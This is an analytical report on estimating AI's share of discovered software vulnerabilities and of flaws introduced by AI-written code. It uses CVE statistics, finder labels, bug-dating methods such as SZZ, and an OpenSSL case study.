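The 230 CVE identifiers are not directly comparable with Garrity's 126 records because some of the 230 belong to flaws that are not yet public. The dashboard listed 95 public CVE records, fewer than Garrity had counted four months earlier. This is probably because Garrity's tracker covers finds outside the dashboard, such as the 28 Firefox flaws, none of which is on Anthropic's list. Adding the 503 GitHub advisories to the 230 CVE identifiers would count some flaws twice, because one finding can have both. Four findings on the public list have two CVE records each, so even the number of CVE identifiers does not equal the number of findings.

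Garrity took the small number of published records as evidence that AI discovery was overhyped. Later figures weaken that argument. Anthropic's public ledger of findings had stalled at 1,611 entries in July but reached 7,349 in November, and reports to maintainers had more than tripled since May. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. If the same share of all 37,966 candidates were real, there would be about 35,800 flaws, equal to 40% of the records all issuers published from January to October.

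That estimate is probably too high. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings for reporting, so the reviewed findings may not be typical, and the confirmed ones include flaws that someone had already reported. But even a tenth of the estimate would be far more than 230. Most of what Anthropic's models have found is missing from the CVE List, so it can't have contributed to the rise so far.

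### Bounds and a correction for missing labels

AI is named in 2,290 of the 89,749 records, or about 2.6%. This is a lower bound on AI's accounting share unless some of the labels are wrong.

The upper bound is much less helpful. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder. If AI found every flaw in the other 57%, its share would be about 60%. In Mosk's linked data, which cover 2024 to 2026, only 27% of records lack a named finder, so the same reasoning would give about 30%. Both figures assume that the named people and teams searched without AI. If many of them had an AI system do the search and didn't say so, the share could be well above 60%.

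To get from these bounds to an estimate, we need to know how often people label AI finds. Let a be the true share of recorded flaws that AI found, and q the share that carry an AI label. Let s be the chance that an AI find gets a label, and f the chance that a human find gets one by mistake. Labelled records come from both groups, so

q = a·s + (1 − a)·f,

and solving for a gives

a = (q − f) / (s − f).

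With q = 2.6% and no false labels, the result depends entirely on s:

| Chance that an AI find is labelled (s) | Share found by AI (a) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 2.6% | 100% |

Even a low rate of false labels can noticeably change the estimate, because q is so small. If a person at an AI company finds a flaw by reading code, a rule that accepts the company's name as a label would count it as an AI find. If this happened to only 0.5% of human finds, the estimate for s = 10% would fall from 26% to 22%.

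Measuring s requires a set of AI finds that the analyst can identify without using the labels. A vendor could supply one from its internal logs, or a researcher could ask a random sample of finders how they worked. The 40 records credited to Anthropic won't work, even though 38 of them name Claude, because VulnCheck found them by searching for the company's name, so a find with no credit could not have been included.

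The value of s also differs greatly between groups of finders. An AI company that reports a flaw to an outside project has good reason to want the credit, whereas a vendor that scans its own code may have no reason to mention the tool. Suppose that outside finders label 80% of their AI finds and vendors label 1%. With the same labelled share q of 2.6%, a is 29% if outsiders make a tenth of all AI finds (s is 8.9%) and 53% if they make a twentieth (s is about 5%).

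AI-named records stayed at 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in every quarter of 2026, while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. If s, the fraction of AI finds whose records name AI, was constant and false labels were rare, then AI's share of finds hardly changed during the year, and finds by people must have grown almost as fast as finds by AI. Alternatively, s may have fallen because more of the AI searching moved inside vendors. If s halved from 10% to 5%, AI's share of finds could have doubled from 26% to 52% without changing the AI-named share of records.

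A fall in s seems more likely, because vendors' and projects' records for their own software grew much faster than those of third-party issuers, and several large vendors say they now scan their code with AI. But none of this measures s, so the human contribution could also be growing.

### How much AI involvement counts as finding

So far, this treats each flaw as found either by AI or by a person. In practice the work is often shared, and Lbath and colleagues offer a scale for how much of it the AI does. It follows the levels used for self-driving cars, and each level depends on what remains for the human:

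| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole search, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the search on a given target with no human intervention |
| A5 | Also chooses its own targets, and works across many of them over long periods |

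Checking the results afterwards does not lower the level. The outside firms that review Claude's findings therefore don't turn them into human finds.

The scale rates what systems have been shown to do, but it also helps sort individual discoveries. The old OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found without help after the opening prompt is an A4 find. The ActiveMQ flaw fits A3 better, because Naveen Sunkavally set up a target for Claude to test. He described the result as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". This flaw counts as an AI discovery if the cut-off is A3, but as a human one if it is A4. A cut-off at A2 would also include flaws that an ordinary fuzzer found after a language model had written its test program.

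The cut-off also changes how fast AI discovery appears to have grown. Lbath and colleagues date the first A2 results on real software to early 2024, the first A3 results to later that year, and the first A4 results to mid-2025. For the same set of flaws, a count that starts at A4 will therefore show almost nothing before mid-2025 and a very steep rise afterwards, while one that starts at A2 will show a gentler rise from a higher base.

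Finder credits are a poor guide to the level of AI involvement. The FreeBSD record credits Nicholas Carlini "using Claude", which suggests that he found the flaw with Claude's help. Yet according to VulnCheck, Anthropic described the flaw as one that Mythos Preview identified and exploited fully autonomously. Mosk's rule would credit Carlini with the discovery. "Using Claude" could also describe someone who found a flaw by hand and asked Claude to explain one function.

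Lbath and colleagues recommend that CVE records name the tool that found each flaw. This would raise s considerably, but it would distinguish A1 from A4 only if the finder also stated who chose the target and who did the search. The correction formula also needs this information, because q, s and f must use the same cut-off. If q includes every record that mentions Claude but s comes from fully autonomous finds, the resulting value of a describes neither group.

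### Flaw type as a substitute for a label

Since most records have no useful label, one could try to infer the finder from the kind of flaw. Mosk calls a flaw "AI-exposed" if it concerns memory safety, such as a program writing past the end of a buffer or using memory it has already released. Mosk reasons that these flaws tend to crash the program or set off an automatic memory checker, so an AI system can test its guesses with very little effort. By this definition, 17.3% of the records from January 2024 to September 2026 are AI-exposed. Mosk uses the measure to compare groups of flaws and does not use it to determine who found a particular flaw.

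A memory-safety flaw is weak evidence of an AI finder. About 70% of the 95 public CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are flaws of this type, but people and fuzzers have been finding them for decades. Using memory-safety flaws as a label for AI discoveries would also miss many AI finds. Anthropic's list includes a way to forge certificates in wolfSSL and a complete bypass of the login check in the messaging program Rocket.Chat, and neither involves memory.

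A flaw's type is really just another error-prone label, so the same correction applies. The share of AI finds that concern memory safety takes the place of s, and the share of human finds that do so takes the place of f. Mosk's group averages imply that memory-safety flaws made up about 18% of records before April 2026 and about 19% afterwards. If we take 18% for human finds and 70% for AI finds, the formula gives

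a = (19 − 18) / (70 − 18) ≈ 2%.

That is roughly the share of records that already name an AI system, so almost every flaw found by AI would have to be labelled as such. This is hard to believe given how little vendors such as Google and Microsoft disclose about individual flaws.

The 70% is the most doubtful input. Mosk quotes Anthropic's researchers saying they focused on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to validate, so the figure reflects what they chose to look for. If only 25% of all AI finds were memory-safety flaws, the formula would give 14%. If AI and people found the same mix of flaws, the denominator would be zero and a flaw's type would not help show whether AI found it. Mosk's results suggest that the mixes may be quite similar, since other flaws rose at least as much as memory-safety flaws at the firms that gained access to Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues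 likewise found growth in every class of vulnerability.

Flaws found by AI may still differ from those found by people in what they let an attacker do. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a Google analysis that found AI-discovered flaws are more likely to enable remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. AI may be better at finding such flaws, or the people who run it may aim it at software where they are common. Lbath and colleagues compared records that name AI with other records from the same issuers, which removes some of the effect of the choice of software, and found that about the same share were rated high or critical. Neither severity nor flaw type is therefore distinctive enough to identify the AI discoveries among the unlabelled records.

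## Dating when a bug entered the code

To sort bugs into old and new, an analyst has to find out when each one entered the code. For open-source software this is often easier than identifying the finder, because developers keep the code in a version control system, usually Git, that records each change as a dated commit. Most dating methods start from the commit that fixed a flaw, because it shows which part of the code was wrong, and work back to the commit that introduced the flaw.

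### Tracing a fix back through the code's history

The standard method is SZZ, which takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe how it works:

1. Find the commit that fixed the bug.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. For each of those lines, look up the earlier commit that last touched it. Git has a command for this, called "blame".
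4. Discard any commit that cannot be responsible, such as one that a developer made after someone had already reported the bug.

The remaining commits are the ones that may have introduced the bug. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) gives an example that suits this approach. A parser in the Linux kernel relied on a wrong assumption about the size of data blocks, and the fix removed the faulty expression. The commit that added that expression had introduced the bug.

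SZZ treats the lines a fix removes as the cause of the bug. But many security fixes only add a missing check. Lyu and colleagues found that 17.47% of bug fixes in the Linux kernel delete no lines, which leaves SZZ with nothing to trace.

Moving or reformatting code can cause another dating error by making an old bug look new. If a developer wrote a faulty line in 2009 and someone re-indented it in 2022, the last commit to touch the line dates from 2022. Later versions of SZZ skip changes to comments and formatting. Skipping reorganised code is harder, and the tools for it only handle Java, whereas the kernel is written in C. Lyu and colleagues also tried following each line back to its first version. This found the right commit in 17.7% of the cases where the fix deleted lines but SZZ had still missed it. However, it also returns many commits that did not introduce the bug, so an analyst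 who always chose the oldest candidate would make many bugs look older than they are.

Partial fixes also make old bugs look new. Suppose a developer partly fixes a flaw from 2005 in 2024, and another developer completes the fix in 2026. The second fix probably edits lines from the first, so SZZ dates the flaw to 2024, although it has been there since 2005. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

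Some flaws arise from two separate changes, neither of which is wrong by itself. In a kernel example from Lyu and colleagues, a developer changed a constant that several files shared. Every file that used the constant then needed a unit conversion, and the developer missed one. The code in that file had been correct when its author wrote it, so tracing its lines gives a date that is too early. The sensible date for such a flaw is the latest of the changes it depends on,

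date of flaw = max(t₁, t₂, …),

because the program is not vulnerable until all of them are in place. If the cut-off falls between the two changes, this rule makes the flaw a new bug, while the age of the older code would make it an old one.

### How often the dates are wrong

The Linux kernel provides a large test of these methods. Since October 2013, its developers have marked bug fixes with a "Fixes" tag naming the commit that introduced the bug. The author of a fix writes the tag, and other developers review it with the rest of the change. Kernel developers have added 11,000 to 13,000 tagged fixes a year since 2019. An analyst can therefore usually date a kernel bug from its tag without running SZZ.

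Lyu and colleagues compared six versions of SZZ with 76,046 pairs of fixes and bug-introducing commits from these tags. They measured precision, the fraction of suspects that were right, and recall, the fraction of true origins that the method found. Both were between 0.40 and 0.60 for every version. The usual summary of the two is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which came to about 0.50.

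Much of this error is unavoidable for any method based on line history. Besides the 17.47% of fixes that delete nothing, about 7.2% delete lines, but the bug came from a change to a different file. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSZZ*, add the two figures and conclude that line history can't trace nearly a quarter of kernel bugs.

AI agents have recently done much better. Risse and Böhme tested several methods on the same sample of kernel fixes:

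| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original SZZ (2005) | 0.54 |
| Best earlier method, which has a language model judge the suspects (2025) | 0.64 |
| Agent that searches the history of every file the fix touched (2026) | 0.81 |

The agent reads the fix, picks out a short piece of text, typically about 21 characters, and searches the earlier commits for it. In one case the fix only added a check for a null pointer, so SZZ had nothing to trace. The agent searched for the name of the function that needed the check and found the commit that had introduced it. The agent did about as well on fixes published after the model's training data ended, so it had not simply memorised the tags. The best combination of agent and model reached 0.86 on those fixes.

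Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. The combinations that Risse and Böhme tested cost $0.04 to $0.63 per fix, so dating the bugs behind 10,000 fixes would cost $400 to $6,300. But the agent still needs a public fix and a public history, which most commercial software lacks.

Risse and Böhme also examined the 13 mistakes the agent made on 100 recent fixes. In four cases, the bug came from a file that the fix did not touch. In three, the developers' own tag looked questionable to Risse and Böhme, who note that they are not kernel experts. This suggests that at least a few percent of the tags are wrong. The true rate could be higher, because they checked only fixes where the agent and the tag disagreed.

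These scores are also stricter than a split into old and new requires. In two of the 13 mistakes the agent picked a commit within three places of the right one, which would rarely move a bug across a cut-off. What matters is how often an error puts a bug on the wrong side. Let a be the true share of old bugs, s the chance that the method dates an old bug as old, and f the chance that it dates a new bug as old. The measured share is then

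m = a·s + (1 − a)·f,

which has the same form as the equation for AI labels. Suppose that s is 90% and f is 5%. If the true share of old bugs rises from 20% to 27%, the measured share rises from 22% to 28%, or by 6 points instead of 7. Dating errors that stay constant make a change look smaller, but they can't create one.

### Dating by the earliest affected release

If the code's history is private, as it is for Windows, an analyst can find the earliest affected version in the CVE record or advisory and look up when the vendor released it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption libraries, measures a flaw's lifetime this way, from the first affected release to the release of the patch. Using the release date fits the definition of an old bug well, because a flaw can't harm users before it is released.

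But vendors write these lists of affected versions to tell customers whether they need to update, so the earliest version listed is often unreliable. Many advisories simply list every version before the fixed one as affected. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a typical vulnerability takes about four years to come to light, but warned that this was probably too long because it counted all those versions as affected.

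Vendors can also leave out unsupported versions, which makes a bug look newer than it is. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, a list of flaws in the widely used encryption library, gives 3.3 as the earliest version affected by one flaw from January 2026, but according to the flaw's description, the vulnerable code arrived in version 3.2.

### How long bugs survived before AI search

People were finding old bugs long before AI tools could. In codeblog (2016), the kernel developer Kees Cook calculated that 556 kernel vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2016 had an average lifetime of about five years, much the same as in an analysis from 2010. The 34 vulnerabilities rated high severity had lasted 6.4 years on average.

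*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) applied SZZ to Android and gave each flaw a minimum and a maximum lifetime. Some of the maximums exceeded 6,000 days, which is longer than Android had existed. A long maximum could mean that Android inherited the flaw from older software, or that the oldest line the fix changed was harmless.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) argues that the average lifetime of a large sample of vulnerabilities can be accurate even when the date of any one flaw is not. Across 11 open-source projects, the average was about four years. Project averages ranged from about two years for Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, to about seven for OpenSSL.

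An accurate average is less helpful for sorting individual bugs into old and new. Dating one bug three years too early and another three years too late leaves the average unchanged, but either error can put a bug on the wrong side of the cut-off. The averages also cover only bugs that someone found and fixed, so they can't show how long the others will last.

Still, they give a rough idea of how many old bugs to expect without AI. Suppose that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which means that a bug's chance of discovery is the same every year however long it has already survived. The share of discovered bugs that are at least a years old is then

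e^(−a/L),

where L is the average lifetime. With an average of four years, 8% of discovered bugs would be at least ten years old. With OpenSSL's seven years, the figure would be 24%. The discovery of a ten-year-old bug is therefore weak evidence that AI found it.

### Old bugs in the records of 2026

Lbath and colleagues measured the age of each bug from the release that introduced it to its fix. From July to October 2026, they counted 6 to 11 times as many bugs per month that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical as they did in 2025. But the share of old bugs among all records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

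An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that an analyst can date 100 flaws in one period and 600 in the next:

| | First period | Second period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bugs | 20 | 162 | 8.1 times |
| Younger bugs | 80 | 438 | 5.5 times |
| All dated flaws | 100 | 600 | 6 times |
| Share that are old | 20% | 27% | 1.35 times |

The number of old bugs grew by a factor of 8.1, because the number of dated flaws grew by a factor of 6 and the share that were old grew by a factor of 1.35. If the share had stayed at 20%, the second period would have had 120 old bugs. The general rise in dated flaws therefore accounts for 100 of the 142 additional old bugs, and the shift towards old bugs accounts for the other 42. Younger bugs also increased, from 80 to 438, which the headline about old bugs would leave out.

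The real figures follow the same pattern, and Lbath and colleagues attribute most of the increase in old, severe bugs to the overall rise in records. The exact split depends on the share that were old to begin with. If that share was 10%, adding 6 to 9 percentage points multiplies it by 1.6 to 1.9. This is a substantial shift, but a 6-fold to 11-fold increase also requires a large rise in the total number of dated records.

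The rising share of records rated high or critical also contributes to the larger figure, because it could increase the count of severe old bugs even if the bugs' ages stayed the same.

The age mix of discovered bugs helps test whether discoveries rose because people searched all code harder. If everyone searched three times as hard and nothing else changed, discoveries of old and young bugs would both triple at first, leaving the old share unchanged. A rise of 6 to 9 percentage points in that share suggests that discovery grew faster for old bugs than for young ones, but it does not show whether AI or people did the extra searching.

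The records with a known age also don't represent software in general. Lbath and colleagues could date most kernel records but only 2% to 3% of the others. The kernel accounts for about a tenth of the records in Mosk's data for 2024 to 2026. If the same percentages apply there, kernel records make up at least about two thirds of all records with a known age. The share of old bugs among all dated records would therefore mostly describe one very large, decades-old program written in C. Many other products are less than ten years old and can't contain a ten-year-old bug unless they inherited it.

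Most records from vendors that keep their code private are undated. Oracle may know when each flaw from its July release entered its code, but outsiders can't work this out from the record. The true share of old bugs could be higher than in the dated records if these vendors are mainly scanning old products, or lower if they are mainly scanning recent code.

### Why discovered bugs tend to be old

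Counting discovered bugs by the year they entered the code will almost always make recent code look less flawed than it is, because people have had little time to find its flaws. With an average lifetime of four years and the same exponential assumption, people would find 22% of flaws within one year, 71% within five and 92% within ten. If developers introduced 1,000 flaws every year, a chart of discovered flaws by year of origin would fall from about 920 for code written ten years ago to about 220 for code written one year ago, even though developers had become no more careful.

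A fairer comparison uses flaws of the same age. An analyst could count the flaws introduced in 2022 that were found within a year and compare that number with the same count for 2025. Even this comparison is hard to interpret if AI tools have made the search faster, because more flaws would be found in their first year even if the code were no worse. The same problem affects attempts to measure flaws in AI-written code.

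This bias can't easily explain why Lbath and colleagues found a larger share of old bugs in 2026 than in 2025. They used the same ten-year threshold for both years, and bugs in recent code had had just as little time to be discovered in 2025 as in 2026.

The choice of targets is a more likely alternative explanation. A tool that searches only old code will find mainly old bugs, even if it is equally good at finding new ones. Stanislav Fort of the AI security company AISLE explains in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days* (2026) that people choose its system's targets, and that the company deliberately chose some of the most heavily audited software in the world. Such software is usually old. The finds therefore show that the system can detect old bugs that others have missed, but not that it is better at detecting old bugs than new ones.

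To separate an AI tool's ability to find old bugs from the choice of where to run it, an analyst could compare bugs found by AI tools with bugs found by people in the same project and the same months. If the AI-found bugs are still older, the choice of software is less likely to explain the difference. People may also aim the AI at different files within the project, so a stronger test would run the tool on a random sample of code of all ages.

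Neither bias makes the count of old bugs wrong, since the four sources describe flaws that someone found and published. The biases matter when readers use that count to estimate how many flaws developers are introducing now, or to judge whether old bugs are running out.

### The OpenSSL flaws of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 OpenSSL announced four vulnerabilities, three of which AISLE's system had found. Fort writes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that one was a 15-year-old memory corruption bug. On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL announced twelve more. AISLE's system had found all of them, although an outside researcher independently reported one 33 days after AISLE did.

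*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's account, which dates three of the twelve to 1998–2000. Fuzzers had tested the code for millions of processor hours, and teams from companies including Google had audited it, without catching them. One is older than OpenSSL itself and came from SSLeay, the library that OpenSSL's first developers built on.

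The earliest affected version in OpenSSL's list gives a different picture of the ages:

| Earliest version listed | Year of release | Number of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.2 | 2015 | 3 |
| 1.1.1 | 2018 | 4 |
| 3.0 | 2021 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 2024 | 2 |
| 3.4 | 2024 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 2025 | 1 |

None of the twelve entries mentions a version older than 1.0.2, so an analyst who relied on the list would date the flaw that came from SSLeay to 2015, more than 14 years too late. The flaw would still count as more than ten years old, since a bug from early 2015 had just passed that age, but the error would badly distort an average lifetime.

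If bugs introduced before 1 January 2025 count as old, eleven of the twelve bugs found by AI are old and one is new. The new one is in a command-line tool that signed only the first 16 megabytes of a large file, which left the rest open to tampering. It affects only versions 3.5 and 3.6, so it was less than a year old.

Under the exponential assumption, an average lifetime of about seven years for OpenSSL flaws means that 24% of discovered flaws would be at least ten years old. That is about three in twelve, which matches the table. But only about 3% would be at least 25 years old, so finding three that old in one batch is unusual. Twelve flaws are too few for a firm conclusion, but they fit the idea that AI can find some bugs that earlier searches were very unlikely to catch.

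OpenSSL rated ten of the twelve bugs low severity, including all three from 1998–2000. The only one it rated high affects version 3.0 and later, so it was less than five years old. A count of severe old bugs based on these ratings would therefore include none of the twelve. A count based on outside scores might include some, because NVD rated a later OpenSSL flaw 9.1 out of 10 although OpenSSL considered it low severity.

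The published list also leaves out some of the newest bugs. AISLE reports six further findings that OpenSSL's developers fixed before the vulnerable code reached any release, so none received a CVE identifier. If these six count as new bugs, the share of old bugs among AISLE's finds falls from eleven in twelve to eleven in eighteen. OpenSSL's maintainers now run AISLE's system on proposed changes. The more new bugs these checks catch before release, the fewer will appear in CVE records, and the larger the share of old bugs among AI discoveries will seem.

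## Counting bugs introduced by new and AI-written code

The number of flaws found in software depends on how many developers add and how hard anyone looks for them. AI affects both, because people now use it both to write code and to look for flaws. AI-written code can therefore add to the CVE count even when a person finds the flaws without using AI.

### Code added times flaws per unit of code

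The number of flaws that enter software in a month, or inflow, is

I = C · v,

where C is the amount of code added and v is the average number of flaws per unit of code. If AI tools and people make mistakes at different rates, this becomes

I = C_people · v_people + C_AI · v_AI.

AI can raise the inflow even if its code is safer than human code. Here is an invented example:

| | Lines added per month | Flaws per 10,000 lines | Flaws added |
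|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: people | 10 million | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| With AI: people | 8 million | 1.0 | 800 |
| With AI: AI tools | 12 million | 0.6 | 720 |
| With AI: total | 20 million | 0.76 | 1,520 |

The average flaw rate fell by 24%, but the amount of code doubled, so the number of new flaws rose by 52%, to 1,520. AI wrote 720 of these flaws but increased the total by only 520, because people would have introduced 1,000 without it.

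The amount of AI-written code has grown. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI agents. Commits with such traces rose from about 75,000 a month in December 2024 to 320,000 by mid-2025, though partly because later snapshots covered more repositories.

However, lines and commits are crude units because they don't distinguish between kinds of code. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found AI code concentrated in tests, documentation and the glue code that connects components, while people still wrote most of the core logic. A thousand lines of tests are much less likely to contain an exploitable flaw than a thousand lines of login code, so C can double without doubling the code that attackers can reach.

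### Tracing a flaw to an AI coding tool

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) runs the main public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. Vibe Security Radar is named after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets AI write it. The method has four main steps:

1. Collect public advisories and look for a link to the commit that fixed each flaw.
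2. Trace the fix back to the commits that may have introduced the flaw, using the line history of the security-relevant files.
3. Check those commits for signatures of 40 AI coding tools. A signature may be a line naming the tool as co-author, an agent's email address or a standard phrase in the commit message.
4. Have a language model work out what caused the flaw and judge whether the AI-signed commit really introduced it.

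The last step removes AI commits that only touched the same file. It can't find AI-written code that has no signature, which is common. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in data up to autumn 2025. A search for the agent's own account would have found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Most of the others had a co-author line or a similar note in the commit message.

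Some AI coding tools leave little or no trace in commits. In the December 2024 data, 92,276 projects contained a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried a trace of it. Cursor left none. Eight of the ten most recent flaws on the radar's dashboard are attributed to Claude Code, which may only reflect how often that tool labels its commits.

False matches are rarer and arise partly because Claude and Devin are also people's names. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discarded 29 of 498 GitHub advisories because of such name collisions. In the remaining 469, the commits cited as fixes showed signs of AI. A careless search could count these as flaws that AI caused, but the evidence concerns only the fixes, and people may have written all of the faulty code.

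Wang and colleagues avoid relying on signatures by training a detector to recognise AI code from its style. But their examples of human code all date from 2008 to 2010, while recent language models generated the AI examples. The detector could therefore classify human code as AI-written because it reflects modern programming habits, which would inflate C_AI and attribute some flaws in human-written code to AI.

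### Monthly counts of records traced to AI-written code

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the radar's monthly counts for early 2026. The totals in this table are from Epoch AI:

| Month | Traced to AI-written code | All CVE records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 6 | 4,275 | 0.14% |
| February 2026 | 15 | 4,417 | 0.34% |
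| March 2026 (part of month) | 35 | 5,923 | 0.59% |

The March share is too low because the count stops before the end of the month. If the 35 cases cover 20 to 24 days and records appeared evenly through March, the share is about 0.8% to 0.9%.

The latest dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 cases from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, of which 43 are rated high or critical. A few have a GitHub advisory but no CVE record. According to Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, the public version still ended on 24 March when the Italian magazine checked it after mid-July. The radar therefore gives no count for the months when the CVE total rose fastest.

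Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told the technology news site The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count is a lower bound and estimated that the true number is 5 to 10 times higher. For March this would mean 175 to 350 records, or roughly 4% to 9% of the total for the days covered.

Zhao bases the estimate on projects such as OpenClaw, the AI assistant launched in November 2025. It had more than 300 advisories and seemed to be heavily vibe-coded, but someone had removed most traces of AI, so the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20 cases. If AI wrote all of OpenClaw's faulty code, the radar missed more than 90% of the flaws.

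The multiple of 5 to 10 may well be too low. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories scanned had a fix that the radar could trace. If AI-written flaws were equally common among the rest, including them would multiply the count by about four. The multiple would then leave a factor of only 1.2 to 2.4 for missing signatures, whereas that factor was about 15 at OpenClaw. But OpenClaw is an extreme case, and many advisories without a public fix probably concern older commercial products, in which AI has written less of the code. The estimate is an informed guess from a few projects, so the true share for March could lie outside the range of 4% to 9%.

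### Flaw rates in laboratory tests and real projects

Laboratory studies measure v by giving models programming tasks and scanning the results. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks from a standard security benchmark and checked the programs with two automatic scanners. The share of first drafts with no alerts ranged from 31% for Haiku 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.8. Between 15% and 22% of the models' attempts to repair their code introduced a new kind of alert.

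The security company Veracode has run a larger test across many models and several languages. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a Veracode executive reports that the models produced secure code in about 55% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models reached 70% or more, while earlier generations scored 50% to 60%. Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. In *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that Claude and GPT-6 led Veracode's ranking by October 2026, but that failures were still frequent.

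Raising the pass rate from 55% to 70% cuts the failure rate from 45% to 30%, or by a third. If developers also used AI for one and a half times as many tasks, the number of failures would stay the same.

These tests exaggerate how often ordinary AI code contains weaknesses. Each of Surikov's 26 tasks, such as building a database query from user input, targets a known type of weakness, and much everyday code involves no such task. Scans of real projects give lower rates. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) searched public GitHub repositories for files whose comments credit an AI tool. Surikov reports that 12.1% of the 7,703 files analysed contained at least one detectable weakness. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 security-related changes proposed by AI agents, of which 104 (15.4%) added at least one alert.

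These percentages don't show that AI code is worse than human code, because none has a human baseline. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that direct comparisons of the two are still few and narrow. Panorama describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers did security tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot improved some aspects of how the code worked but did not significantly improve its security, and many developers did not notice that their solutions were unsafe.

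The flaw rate also depends on the code an agent starts from. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested whether agents working at places with known memory-safety flaws in real C and C++ projects would copy the unsafe pattern into new code. Such a copy counts as a new bug even if the original is 20 years old, so an unfixed old flaw can add to the inflow of new bugs.

Scanner results can't support a claim about the number of published CVE records. An alert leads to a record only if the flaw is real, an attacker can reach it, the code ships in a product, someone finds the flaw and an issuer accepts it. The radar has only 78 cases, but they have passed all or nearly all of these steps, so they are much better evidence about the CVE count.

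The radar's cases don't give a flaw rate either. That would require the amount of code as well as the number of flaws:

v_AI / v_people = (F_AI / F_people) ÷ (C_AI / C_people),

where F counts the flaws that each group introduced in the same projects and period. The radar provides only a lower bound on F_AI. For C_AI, *LLMVul* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 2% of commits in production repositories carry an AI attribution. Missing signatures reduce both counts. If they are equally common in flawed and sound code, and AI's share of each is small, most of that error cancels. A study that measured flaws and code in the same projects could therefore estimate the relative flaw rate fairly well without finding every AI commit.

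### Flaws that never enter the records

Developers and tools remove many flaws before release. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a program written entirely by AI, points out that earlier measurements of AI error rates miss mistakes fixed before the code was committed. A laboratory test of first drafts can overstate how many flaws reach release, because it counts those that a developer's tests or a second AI pass might have removed. An AI tool that makes many mistakes but corrects most of them would therefore have a high error rate in such a test but add few entries to the CVE List.

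Other flaws reach users but never get a CVE record. Help Net Security reports a warning that this is true of flaws in the throwaway applications AI assistants now create. For example, a company's internal booking tool might have a broken login check that exposes customer data, but there is little reason to publish a record if nobody else runs the tool.

Researchers can study some of these programs directly. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, published in June 2026, collected real applications, used several AI agents to audit their code, and then checked the findings. Panorama mentions a preliminary study of vibe-coded applications that found temporary logic left in production, exposed passwords or keys, and missing access checks.

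These omissions are a serious problem for estimating the harm from AI-written code, because the CVE List could be missing most of the flaws. They matter much less for explaining the rise in published records, because a flaw without a record can't have added to the total.

### How large the inflow was in 2026

A larger inflow of flaws increases discoveries only gradually, because people take years to find most of them. Suppose that discoveries have been keeping pace with the inflow and that the inflow suddenly rises to g times its old level. If flaws last L years on average and the chance of finding each one stays constant, then after t years discoveries have grown by a factor of

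1 + (g − 1)(1 − e^(−t/L)).

If bugs have an average lifetime of four years, doubling the inflow of new bugs raises discoveries by only 22% after one year and 39% after two. Quadrupling discoveries within two years would require the inflow to rise almost ninefold, or almost sixfold with Chromium's average lifetime of about two years. Growth in discoveries would also be fastest at the start and then slow down, whereas the CVE total changed little during most of 2025 and then quadrupled within ten months.

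Faster searching shortens these delays, as it did for OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The first came less than three months after the launch. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 by 15 May. So many advisories so soon required both a large inflow of new bugs and intense scrutiny.

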